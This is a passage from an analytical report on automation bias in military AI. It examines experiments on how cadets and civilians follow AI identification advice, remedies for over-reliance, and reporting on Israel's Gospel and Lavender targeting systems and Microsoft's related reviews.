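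Stable crews can trust each other too much. The adviser on Vincennes had served aboard for five years and trusted his shipmates more than his console. Experience with automation does not always prevent errors either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study in which experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones.

Hawley's model is the "high-reliability organization", such as an air traffic control center or a nuclear submarine, whose members stay wary even when things are going well. He did not think Patriot units had become one, although they were small and specialized and had already shot down two friendly aircraft. An organization whose platform has 100,000 users has little chance of making all of them that wary. It would do better to focus on the few hundred posts where a wrong label can lead to a strike, and keep people in them long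 enough to see the software fail.

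## Experiments on how soldiers and civilians follow AI advice

Researchers can't isolate the effect of training by comparing the Patriot and Aegis accidents, because the crews also differed in mission, equipment and luck. In an experiment, they can choose when the advice is wrong and count how many people follow it. In 2022, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn ran an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries did a simple military task, deciding whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In May 2025, they and Laura Resnick Samotin, who works at the US Military Academy at West Point, gave the same task to 236 cadets there.

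### The aircraft-identification task

Participants learn to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They then go through these steps:

1. **Practice.** They identify five aircraft in clear pictures with no time limit, and the survey tells them after each one whether they were right.
2. **First answer.** A partly hidden aircraft appears, and they have 10 seconds (7 in some rounds) to call it friendly or enemy.
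3. **Advice.** A "team member" offers an identification. The survey describes this adviser as either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and as either extensively tested and trained for these conditions or still in testing and training.
4. **Final answer.** The survey reminds them of their first answer, and they keep it or change it.

After the practice, each participant completed ten rounds, five easier and five harder. In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time. An adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than one described as still in testing.

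The first answer is the most useful part of the design because researchers need it to distinguish a person who gave in to bad advice from one who would have made the same mistake alone.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 1,000 people in each of the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. They measured how often people changed their answers after receiving the AI's advice and compared this with their background in AI, scored from their exposure to the subject, experience with programming and AI tools, and answers to two quiz questions.

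People who scored lowest on background in AI changed their answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with more background and 16 percent for those at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. On this account, beginners are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and experts know when to check it.

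The rise is better supported than the fall. Three quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody scored above 0.9. The published coefficients give 16 percent only at a score of 1.0, so that figure appears to be extrapolated beyond the sample. At the highest scores in the sample, the coefficients give roughly 19 percent, about the same as for beginners.

Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with more AI background used the AI's advice better. Accuracy in this group, by the study's measure, rose with AI background from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent.

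Horowitz and Kahn did not assign anyone to learn about AI, so their study can't show that a short course would make soldiers rely too much on it. The study is still a good reason to test people before and after a course like the Marine Corps' 45-minute one, which probably leaves most of them with a little knowledge of AI.

### West Point cadets and matched civilians

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It counted errors only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice, and only when the advice came from an "AI".

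| Measure | Cadets | Civilians | Share of what |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |
| Same error, adjusted estimate | 8.3% | 18.2% | Easier rounds in which the AI was wrong |
| "Algorithm aversion" | 44.4% (229 of 516) | 45.1% (718 of 1,592) | All easier rounds with AI advice, right or wrong |

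The two pairs of error rates are consistent but have different denominators. The 702 civilians each did five easier rounds, and about 45 percent of rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 trials, close to the 1,592 in the study. The AI was right in about half of these, so nobody could have followed wrong advice in them. Excluding those trials roughly doubles the rates, to about 8 and 18 percent.

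The adjusted estimates are therefore the right measure of what share of wrong recommendations people accept. They also account for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The gap between cadets and civilians is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the cadets made only 20 of these errors. In a simpler version of the statistical model, the gap is 10.5 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval about 3 to 18).

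### What the study counted as aversion

Kahn and colleagues drew two conclusions that do not hold up, because their count almost certainly includes people who agreed with the AI from the start. They inferred from the similar aversion rates that whatever protects cadets from wrong advice does not make them more willing to take correct advice. They also concluded that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice.

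The AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. Cadets could reject correct advice only if their own first answer was wrong. They got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, so their first answer was probably wrong in about 60 of the 258 trials, or somewhat more under time pressure. Yet the study reports 229 cases of aversion. For all of those to be real, cadets would have had to get nearly nine in ten first answers wrong in these 258 trials, which were the easier ones.

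The paper says it counted only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals don't match that rule. The most likely explanation is that the study coded everyone who kept their answer after correct advice as averse, including those whose first answer was already correct. That coding would put both rates a little under 50 percent, because half the advice was correct in both groups and most people kept their answers.

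Calculating a true rate of aversion requires the number of trials in which the AI was right and the participant was wrong. The published totals don't include that number, so the study does not establish whether cadets and civilians differ in aversion.

The same check makes the main result look stronger, because only people whose first answer was right could switch from a right answer to a wrong one. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice, about 11 percent of cadets and 35 percent of civilians whose first answers were right switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. The published gap may understate how much better the cadets were at keeping a correct answer.

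### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training in warfighting and AI probably helps explain the result, but acknowledge that they can't prove it. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) was less careful, presenting a comparison of two groups as a finding about the effect of training. It also described the error as trusting a mistaken chatbot, although the AI in the experiment only classified an aircraft as friendly or enemy.

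The evidence for training is suggestive. Cadets scored nearly twice as high as the civilians on AI knowledge and were more skeptical of AI. The share of civilians who thought AI more accurate than humans was 27 percentage points higher than the share who disagreed, while among cadets it was 7 points lower. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing, while the label made almost no difference to the matched civilians. The cadets responded sensibly to the information they had, even though the label was uninformative in this experiment. However, an undeserved "extensively tested" label on a real system could mislead the most attentive users.

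But the groups differed in many other ways. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, which selects its students. The academy emailed 529 cadets, and 236 volunteered and completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians also answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and mostly before chatbots became popular. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognizing an aircraft doesn't depend on knowing about technology. That is true of the first answer, but people's willingness to change it after hearing from an AI could easily have shifted in three years.

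The civilians' practice scores are a bigger problem. Even with clear pictures and unlimited time, they chose correctly between two answers 52 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. Many may have misunderstood the task or made little effort. People who are guessing lose nothing by taking advice, so switching to the AI's answer is poor evidence that they trust AI too much. In the nine-country study, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got none right.

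The gap between cadets and civilians remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill and can't measure how hard someone tried in the next ten, so the adjustment probably corrects for only part of the difference in skill and effort.

The same model provides little evidence that AI education was the cause. Participants' AI background scores made no detectable difference to how often they followed wrong advice once the model accounted for which group they belonged to. Kahn and colleagues also place the cadets further along the nine-country curve, toward good calibration, but the formula from that study peaks at a score of about 0.42. The cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly different version of the scale, which would put them near the point of greatest over-reliance. West Point may still protect cadets in a way the score doesn't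 measure, for example by teaching them to stick to a judgment under pressure.

Cadets also treated the human analyst and the AI almost alike, so the experiment may mostly have measured how readily people take advice from any source rather than how they respond to automation in particular.

An academy could settle much of this by giving a random half of a class a lesson on AI errors and testing everyone a month later. Even a clear success would apply mainly to cadets, who have four years of full-time education, and less to a sergeant who gets Maven after a six-hour course. Horowitz told Defense One that cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

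### How many errors pass in 1,000 recommendations

Suppose a model labels 1,000 vehicles as missile launchers and 50 of the labels are wrong. Reviewers would accept about 4 of the wrong labels at the cadets' rate of 8.3 percent, and about 9 at the civilians' rate of 18.2 percent.

Those figures cover only the reviewers who gave up a right answer because of the AI's advice. Some reviewers would have mistaken the truck for a launcher even without the AI, and advice that matches their answer gives them no reason to look again. The practice scores allow a rough estimate of these errors.

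| Fate of the 50 wrong labels | Reviewers like the cadets | Reviewers like the civilians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer was right, then switched to the AI's answer | 4 | 9 |
| Reviewer was wrong already and the AI agreed | 12 | 24 |
| Total that pass | 16 | 33 |

Reviewers who can't do the task well account for most of the errors that get past review, so teaching analysts to recognize launchers could prevent more errors than teaching them about automation bias.

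A reviewer with the cadets' skill would start out wrong on about 220 of the other 950 recommendations, where the AI is correct. If the reviewer kept half of those wrong answers despite the AI's advice, that would add about 110 errors, far more than the 16 that passed because the AI was wrong. With an aid this accurate, rejecting good advice can cause more errors than accepting bad advice, so the flaw in the measure of aversion is serious. But the two mistakes have different consequences, since wrongly accepting a launcher label can kill a truck driver, while wrongly rejecting one can leave a launcher free to fire.

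### When the advice comes first

Participants in the aircraft experiment always answered before they saw the advice, whereas analysts in the public demonstrations of Maven see the truck with a box already around it. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 experiments, including one in which Agudo and colleagues varied this order. People who saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own judgment were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong. The West Point rates may therefore be too low for software that displays its label immediately.

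Professionals can do much worse than the cadets did. In one of the reviewed experiments, 27 radiologists scored mammograms after seeing an AI's suggested score. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 percent among the least experienced and from 82 percent to 46 percent among the most experienced. These figures aren't directly comparable with the aircraft results, because a mammogram score has more than two possible values, but they are a reason to doubt that experts will catch most of an AI's errors.

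In another experiment, people stuck more closely to the AI's answer when they had less time to decide, and trusted their own judgment more when they had longer to look before seeing the AI's answer. An analyst with ten minutes, the original video and a colleague to ask could therefore do considerably better than a cadet with ten seconds and one picture. But some press reports, which others dispute, described reviewers in Gaza spending seconds on each target.

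In three of the experiments that Romeo and Conti reviewed, people mainly followed advice that fitted what they already believed, rather than favouring AI advice in general. For example, Dutch participants judging teachers were more inclined to act on a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan-sounding name. Similarly, an analyst who expects launchers in a valley might accept a wrong label there but question the same label in a city, a difference that a single acceptance rate would hide.

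The aircraft experiment also did not test errors of omission. Participants always had an aircraft to identify, so they could not overlook one that the AI had failed to flag. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants used software that warns about dangerous prescriptions. They missed prescribing mistakes that the software did not flag and acted on warnings that were wrong, although correct warnings greatly reduced the number of mistakes. Another experiment in the 2025 review found that people had more trouble noticing a target the AI had missed than a false alarm. If a unit rarely accepts false labels, that is therefore only weak evidence that it would notice a real launcher the AI had not marked with a box.

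### What senior officers say they trust

Cadets also do not approve strikes. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Paul Lushenko, who teaches at the Army War College, surveyed higher-ranking officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. He asked them to imagine a large war and rate their trust in a series of AI systems. He randomly varied nine features, including the system's precision, its autonomy, the number of civilian deaths and who regulated the system.

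On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Trust fell furthest, to 0.47, for systems that caused the most civilian deaths. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09 compared with no regulation. Which other countries had adopted the system made no clear difference.

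These priorities are reasonable, and they suggest that officers do not embrace new machines uncritically. One officer wanted accuracy above 95 percent before trusting a strike system for which no human could be held accountable. A system with exactly 95 percent accuracy would still produce the 50 wrong labels in the example above.

Officers in the survey judged hypothetical systems, and their answers are a poor guide to what they would do with a real one. In an experiment in the 2025 review, radiologists rated advice lower when they thought it came from an AI but relied on it anyway. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) warned similarly that officers can approve AI they don't trust. A general's stated skepticism about AI is therefore a weak safeguard.

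### Why better aids can lead to more missed errors

People also check an aid's advice less when they have come to trust it. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a review of earlier research, reports that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that clinicians are least likely to catch an aid's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending.

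Kahn and colleagues take the finding to mean that greater accuracy increases automation bias. The comparison doesn't fully support this, because the two aids differed in steadiness as well as accuracy. An aid's occasional bad spells may keep people alert even if its average accuracy is high. But the claim is plausible, since someone who has seen 200 correct labels in a row has little reason to open the next video.

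A less accurate model would not necessarily be safer. If the error rate in the example fell from 5 percent to 2 percent, the model would produce 20 wrong labels instead of 50. Reviewers like the cadets would then have to accept 21 percent of the wrong labels, up from 8.3 percent, to make as many errors from following the AI as they did before. A more accurate model is usually still worth having, but it may prevent fewer errors than its test score suggests.

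Lyell and Coiera also linked automation bias to mental effort and to tasks where the aid's answer is hard to verify. The prescribing experiment fits this less well, because neither harder tasks nor interruptions changed the number of errors. The research is uneven, and Lyell and Coiera noted that few studies had reported a statistical comparison with a control group. Even so, showing the original video beside the label takes little effort and would make the label easier to check.

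### Trials of remedies

Making people think before they see an AI's answer has some of the best experimental support as a way to reduce overreliance. According to Romeo and Conti, Buçinca and colleagues tested this by having participants ask for the AI's advice, wait for it, or give their own answer first. These participants relied less on wrong advice than those who received an explanation or a statement of uncertainty with the advice, and the groups did about equally well when the AI was right.

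People disliked these designs because using them took more effort, and they trusted the less helpful designs more. An office that chose Maven's screens based on user preference might therefore pick the version that leads users to make more errors.

Having people answer before they see the AI's advice has drawbacks. In a medical experiment by Cabitza and colleagues, some people stuck to their first answer when the AI disagreed, while others trusted the AI too much later because it had agreed with them. Showing the AI's advice first improved accuracy overall, although it made wrong advice more persuasive. Hiding every label until an analyst has judged the vehicle would also remove much of the speed that commanders want.

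A headquarters could instead hide the label on a random 5 percent of images. At 20 seconds each, reviewing those 50 images in every 1,000 would take about 17 minutes, and the results would continually track how well the analysts and the model each perform separately. Because strikes are far fewer than detections, a second analyst could identify every vehicle in a proposed strike from the video without seeing the label.

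Warning people that a system can make errors seems to make them check its advice more thoroughly than telling them they are responsible. Cordula Kupfer and colleagues tested both messages in *Check the box!* (2023), using software that helps select job applicants. People warned about errors spent an average of 74 seconds on one of the detailed views, compared with 55 seconds for those told they were responsible and 48 for the control group. These averages are rough because each group had only about 30 people and times varied widely within groups. The warned group also spent less time on a less detailed view, so some of the effect was a shift of attention to the evidence. People who checked more thoroughly also tended to make better decisions.

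An older review, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), listed emphasis on accountability among the measures that might help, so the question remains open. But the newer trial gives some support for handing users a card of common errors as well as reminding them that they are responsible.

Explaining AI advice to users has helped less than hoped. Heat maps showing radiologists which parts of an image most influenced the AI improved their accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged overdiagnosis when it was wrong, apparently because they concentrated on the highlighted areas. In other experiments, complicated explanations increased people's mental load, and very simple ones made them more likely to accept the AI's errors. An explanation can make a wrong label more convincing without giving the analyst a new way to test it.

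Knowledge of the task looks more promising than knowledge of AI. In one experiment, non-experts who received information about the subject relied less on the AI's wrong predictions. In another, with 210 nurses and physicians, those trained in wound care were less likely to agree with false advice about wounds. This suggests that Maven users would benefit more from an hour on how launchers differ from pipe trucks than from another hour on how neural networks work.

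The order in which people learn about a system's strengths and weaknesses can also matter. People who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underrated what it could do, while those who saw its strengths first relied on it too much. Drills that mix right and wrong labels from the start might avoid both problems.

Language models are harder to deal with. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians using an advanced language model showed significant automation bias when the model was wrong. An analyst can identify a truck before seeing the model's label, but nobody will read several hundred pages and write a summary before opening the software's. A reviewer could instead write down in advance the five facts the summary must contain, then look for them in the sources. This would take minutes instead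 of hours, but it would miss any important fact the reviewer had not thought to ask about.

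## Israel's target-generation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers say that commanders in the war in Gaza decided how little checking a target needed, whereas people in the experiments chose for themselves how far to follow the advice they received. The officers mainly describe two systems. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings, tunnels and rocket launchers to strike. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller militant group.

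Gospel is fairly well documented because the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) have publicized it. Nearly everything known about Lavender comes from unnamed sources, partly because Israel makes it a crime to describe military technology without government approval. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI, cautioned that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the IDF gives them access to its systems.

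### What Gospel and Lavender do

*Israel Built An ‘AI Factory’ For War. It Unleashed It In Gaza* (Dwoskin, 2024), a Washington Post investigation, gave one of the most detailed accounts of both systems. It drew on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people familiar with them. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, helped build a database called "the pool" to hold all military intelligence. Hundreds of algorithms search this data, and Gospel combines their predictions to produce the coordinates of possible targets. One algorithm searches satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide digging. An analyst vets each possible target, and a senior officer adds those that pass to the target bank, the military's list of people and places it could attack. A former officer said the tools did a week's work in 30 minutes.

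Lavender raises a person's score if they are in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, appear in Hamas files, or often change address and phone number. Families fleeing bombardment also change address, so that last clue probably became less useful once the war began. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerts operators when a person flagged by Lavender enters the family home.

Aviv Kohavi, a former IDF chief of staff, said analysts used to produce 50 new targets a year in Gaza and that Gospel produced 100 a day. On November 2, 2023, the IDF announced that Gospel had helped it bomb 12,000 targets in Gaza. That is about 450 a day since the Hamas attack of October 7, so either Gospel had become much faster than Kohavi's figure or many of the targets came from the older target bank. By mid-December Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using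 an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The IDF said AI had selected many of them while reducing civilian casualties. It does not appear to have published how many turned out to be what Gospel had predicted.

### The officers' account in +972 Magazine

Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham revealed Lavender in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, and its Hebrew sister site Local Call. *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) reported the testimony of six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets during the war. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks and that it flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists and did not have to examine the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

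The officers also said the army knew that about 10 percent of Lavender's identifications were errors. Some of the people it flagged had only a loose connection to a militant group, or none. The figure came from a random sample, which led the intelligence unit to conclude that Lavender was 90 percent accurate and the IDF to approve its extensive use, according to Ynet. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people flagged, about 3,700 of them were flagged wrongly. The sample is the closest these accounts come to a proper test of the model, but the reviewers presumably checked its identifications against the unit's own intelligence, so an informant's mistake that had entered both would have counted as correct.

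In a passage of the report that the AI Incident Database reproduces, two of the officers said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative that Lavender marked. The army had previously allowed none for such targets. Another officer said the army used cheaper unguided bombs on junior targets because it was short of expensive ones. The officers said the army systematically attacked targets in their homes, usually at night with their families present, because the targets were easier to find there.

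The Guardian published the same testimony, but +972 had shared its accounts with the newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so this was not independent confirmation. Abraham described two kinds of sources to the Global Investigative Journalism Network for its profile *+972 and Local Call*. Some are whistleblowers who want Israelis to know what is happening, while others speak openly because they think everything the army does in this war is justified. The second group's testimony about the loose rules is probably more persuasive, because they have no obvious reason to make the army look careless, but readers usually can't tell which kind of source is speaking.

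### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF responded in an April 2024 statement to the Guardian that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence about members of armed groups, and not a list of people whom the army may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also said commanders weigh the expected military advantage of each strike against the expected civilian harm, and do not carry out strikes when the harm would be excessive. The IDF rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

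Much of this is compatible with the officers' testimony, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described what people did. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) observed that the IDF did not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. Even the fixed allowance of 15 or 20 civilian deaths could be consistent with case-by-case assessment if it was a ceiling and commanders often approved fewer deaths or refused the strike.

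The IDF said it does not use AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". But three people familiar with the systems told The Washington Post that Lavender scores the likelihood that someone belongs to a militant group, and an intelligence officer separately told the Associated Press that the scores run from 0 to 100, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Such a score is a prediction in the ordinary sense. The IDF may mean that an analyst, not the software, makes the official identification. If so, its description of Lavender as a database still omitted the scoring, which is the system's most important feature.

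### Twenty seconds or five hours

The Washington Post's sources said analysts at Israel's targeting center took between three minutes and five hours to vet a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender. Kahn and colleagues cite that investigation in a footnote to their West Point study, where they write that early reports of reviews lasting seconds were "likely incorrect". In their view, the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted.

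They are probably right about the commanders but too quick to dismiss the accounts of short reviews. In the same investigation, a soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male, which is almost exactly what Abraham's source described. The range of three minutes to five hours may be accurate for the targeting center but not for every unit. The 20 seconds could also be the time an officer took to give final approval, after someone else had spent longer on the intelligence. None of these people has published a log of review times, so nobody outside the IDF can work out how common the very short reviews were.

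Judging by the available staff numbers, short reviews seem to have been at least partly a choice. About 300 soldiers worked around the clock at the targeting center early in the war. If each worked eight hours a day, that made 2,400 hours of work daily. Spending half an hour on each of the 37,000 people Lavender flagged would take 18,500 hours, or about eight days. Not all 300 soldiers were reviewers, and Gospel's targets had to be vetted too, so three or four weeks might be more realistic. That is a short time for deciding whether to kill people in their homes, even if it was too long for commanders who wanted targets at once.

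### Rules that changed with the war

+972 and The Washington Post both report that the army relaxed several checks at about the same time. The table combines their accounts. The IDF disputes this description of its wartime practice.

| Rule | Before October 2023 | Early in the war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence to support a Lavender prediction | Two pieces of human-derived intelligence | One, and in some cases none |
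| Approval | A senior officer and a military lawyer validated each entry in the target bank | Officers could adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence |
| Civilian deaths allowed for a junior militant | None | Up to 15 or 20 |

An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer still has to sign off on any recommendation. It is less clear whether a legal adviser still approves each target. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that officers told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and a legal adviser approved it, but that pressure to speed up grew after October 7. "They really shouted at us," one recalled. The IDF's statement says that its policy on who counts as a lawful target did not change during the war, but that claim does not cover how much evidence an analyst needs before deciding that someone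 is one.

Practice also differed between units. The targeting center had analysts who could open the information behind each prediction, while some soldiers in the Gaza division barely knew the tool. A person familiar with the work thought it was acceptable to halve the checks because of the war, but told The Washington Post that "the problem was that then they sometimes cut all the work." A headquarters that saw only the written rule would have thought that every target still had one independent source.

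Senior commanders' daily intelligence reports did not distinguish an algorithm's findings from a human analyst's, and a former senior official doubted that even the people who wrote the reports always knew the difference. Reviewers had already found weaknesses in some of the tools, but a commander who knew this would still not have known which reports to doubt. One internal audit found that software for processing Arabic missed important slang, and another found that a language tool was less accurate than a human officer. Hamas members often used the word for watermelon to mean a bomb, and the software could not distinguish this from talk about fruit.

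The army also simplified its estimates of civilian harm. Analysts in one unit had to assess about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower and dividing that number by the number of people who normally lived in the district. If the result was 25 percent or less, the software showed a green light, and a commander could decide whether to bomb. Just Security reported that the IDF had long divided Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks, and criticized a similar statistical method as severely limited.

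Suppose 10,000 people normally live in a district and the cell tower counts 2,000 phones. The software calculates that 20 percent of residents remain and shows green. If half the people still there are children without phones, or adults whose batteries are dead, the district holds 4,000 people, or 40 percent. Even a correct figure would be an average for the district, so the building on the commander's list might still be full because it has a strong basement. The soldier who described the method said that phoning residents would have been more accurate but much slower.

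Public accounts describe a sample checked before Lavender came into wide use, but none appears to describe regular sampling of its results during the war. Such checks would have been most useful just after the army lowered its standards. They could also have caught errors unrelated to identification. Sources told +972 that the army sometimes bombed a house after the person it was tracking had left, because time had passed since the alert. Recording how old each alert was at the time of the strike would have shown how often this happened.

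### Individual bias or commanders' policy

An analyst who believes that Lavender is always right shows automation bias. If analysts know that one in ten of its identifications is wrong and approve them all because the rules permit it, they have judged the software correctly, and the commanders who wrote the rules have decided that the errors are acceptable.

Most of the testimony fits the second description. Commanders authorized wide use after seeing an error rate, reduced the required evidence and set the allowance for civilian deaths. Analysts could open the intelligence behind a prediction and check it. In their account of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues treat over-reliance as an operator's error unless procedures tell operators to follow recommendations without critical thought. The procedures that Abraham's sources describe came close to doing that.

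There are also signs that individual officers relied too heavily on Lavender. Abraham reported that some treated its output "as if it were a human decision". In a Guardian article reprinted by Ednews, one officer said he trusted a "statistical mechanism" more than a grieving soldier. "The machine did it coldly," the officer said. "And that made it easier." The officer may have been right about soldiers who had lost friends on October 7, but a model trained and configured by people in the same army could share their assumptions. Permissive rules can also lead people to trust predictions too much over time, because those who never have to check them don't find out when they are wrong.

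The cutoff score is probably the clearest case of a policy decision that could look like a software error. Lavender produces scores, and a person has to choose the score above which the army treats someone as a militant. Suppose 5,000 people score above 90, and 95 percent of them are militants. Another 15,000 score between 70 and 90, and 70 percent of them are. With a cutoff of 90, the list wrongly includes 250 people. Lowering the cutoff to 70 raises that number to 4,750, even though the model and the analysts perform as well as before. Anyone relying on a sample taken at the old cutoff would also think the list was 95 percent accurate when the true figure had fallen to 76 percent.

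The allowance for civilian deaths could matter even more. If 100 strikes targeted people whom Lavender had marked as junior militants, 10 of them wrongly, a limit of 15 civilian deaths per strike would allow up to 1,500 bystander deaths in addition to the 10 people wrongly targeted. A perfect model would have prevented the 10 wrong strikes, leaving a maximum of 1,350 deaths. Keeping the flawed model but lowering the limit to one would leave a maximum of 110, including the 10 people wrongly targeted. These figures are ceilings, not estimates of how many people died, but they show why better identification could not have provided most of the protection for civilians.

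Several experts who spoke to +972 Magazine placed responsibility on people for similar reasons. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said "those are human decisions." The technology still made a difference. The Washington Post reported that the army was running out of targets in its existing bank, and that Gospel let it continue bombing at the same pace. Under the same loose rules, commanders would have done far less damage with 50 new targets a year than with 100 a day.

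The main problem was command policy rather than individual bias. Teaching analysts about Lavender's typical errors, planting false identifications in drills and hiding the score until they had looked at the evidence could reduce bias, but would not help much when a commander has told analysts that they need not look. Changing that policy requires someone with authority over the commander. An army could require a named general and a legal adviser to approve any change to the cutoff, the number of sources or the civilian limit, and to record the reason. It could also make each relaxation expire after, say, 14 days unless they renewed it after seeing a new sample. Analysts would still need training, because they could apply a good rule carelessly. Commanders also have a legal duty to take feasible precautions, and a dated record of each change would let a court or inspector ask why a second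 source was feasible in September but not in October.

### What Microsoft could see

The IDF has not let outsiders audit Lavender or Gospel, but Microsoft, one of its suppliers, investigated how an Israeli unit used its products. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Fortune (2025), had found that the military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology rose sharply after October 7, and Microsoft's employees and others then pressed the company about it. Microsoft (2025) announced in May 2025 that it had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm, and had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

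Microsoft admitted in the same statement that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what happened in the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supplied. The finding of no evidence was therefore much weaker than it sounded, because the investigators could not check many of the places where evidence might have been.

Three months later, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls. The joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources in the company and Israeli intelligence. The documents suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200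 million hours of audio, but it was unclear how much belonged to Unit 8200. Three intelligence sources said the unit had used the recordings to plan airstrikes in Gaza. Others said the system had saved Israeli lives by detecting planned attacks.

Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate. On September 25, 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit in Israel's defense ministry. He wrote that reviewers had used Microsoft's financial statements, internal documents and messages, and had never opened the customer's data. They found evidence that supported parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's records appear to contradict the IDF, which had denied after the August report that Microsoft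 was helping it store or process data, or had ever done so.

The final account, Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, left the factual findings unchanged in June 2026. Business records can show that a customer bought a great deal of storage and used translation software, but not whether a particular recording helped someone choose a target or whether an analyst checked the translation. The published findings do not mention Lavender or Gospel and neither confirm nor refute the claim about airstrikes.

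### Why the second review found more

Microsoft's first review missed the storage project even though some of the company's engineers had reportedly worked with Unit 8200 every day. *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the human rights institute IHRB, attributes this partly to the best-informed staff, who were based in Israel, telling the reviewers the least. This explanation is plausible, but Microsoft has not confirmed it. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that the company investigated whether its Israeli subsidiary had been open enough with headquarters, and the subsidiary's chief and several other managers left, The Decoder wrote. Microsoft's summary does not mention the departures.

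The institute also credits outside journalism, rather than internal criticism, with prompting Microsoft to act. This is right about the second review, which Microsoft opened nine days after the Guardian's article because the allegations were new and precise. Complaints from employees and the public had helped bring about the first review, but they lacked the details reviewers needed to know where to look. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not access under its privacy commitments. As with the NGC2 memo, outsiders learned the important details from a leak.

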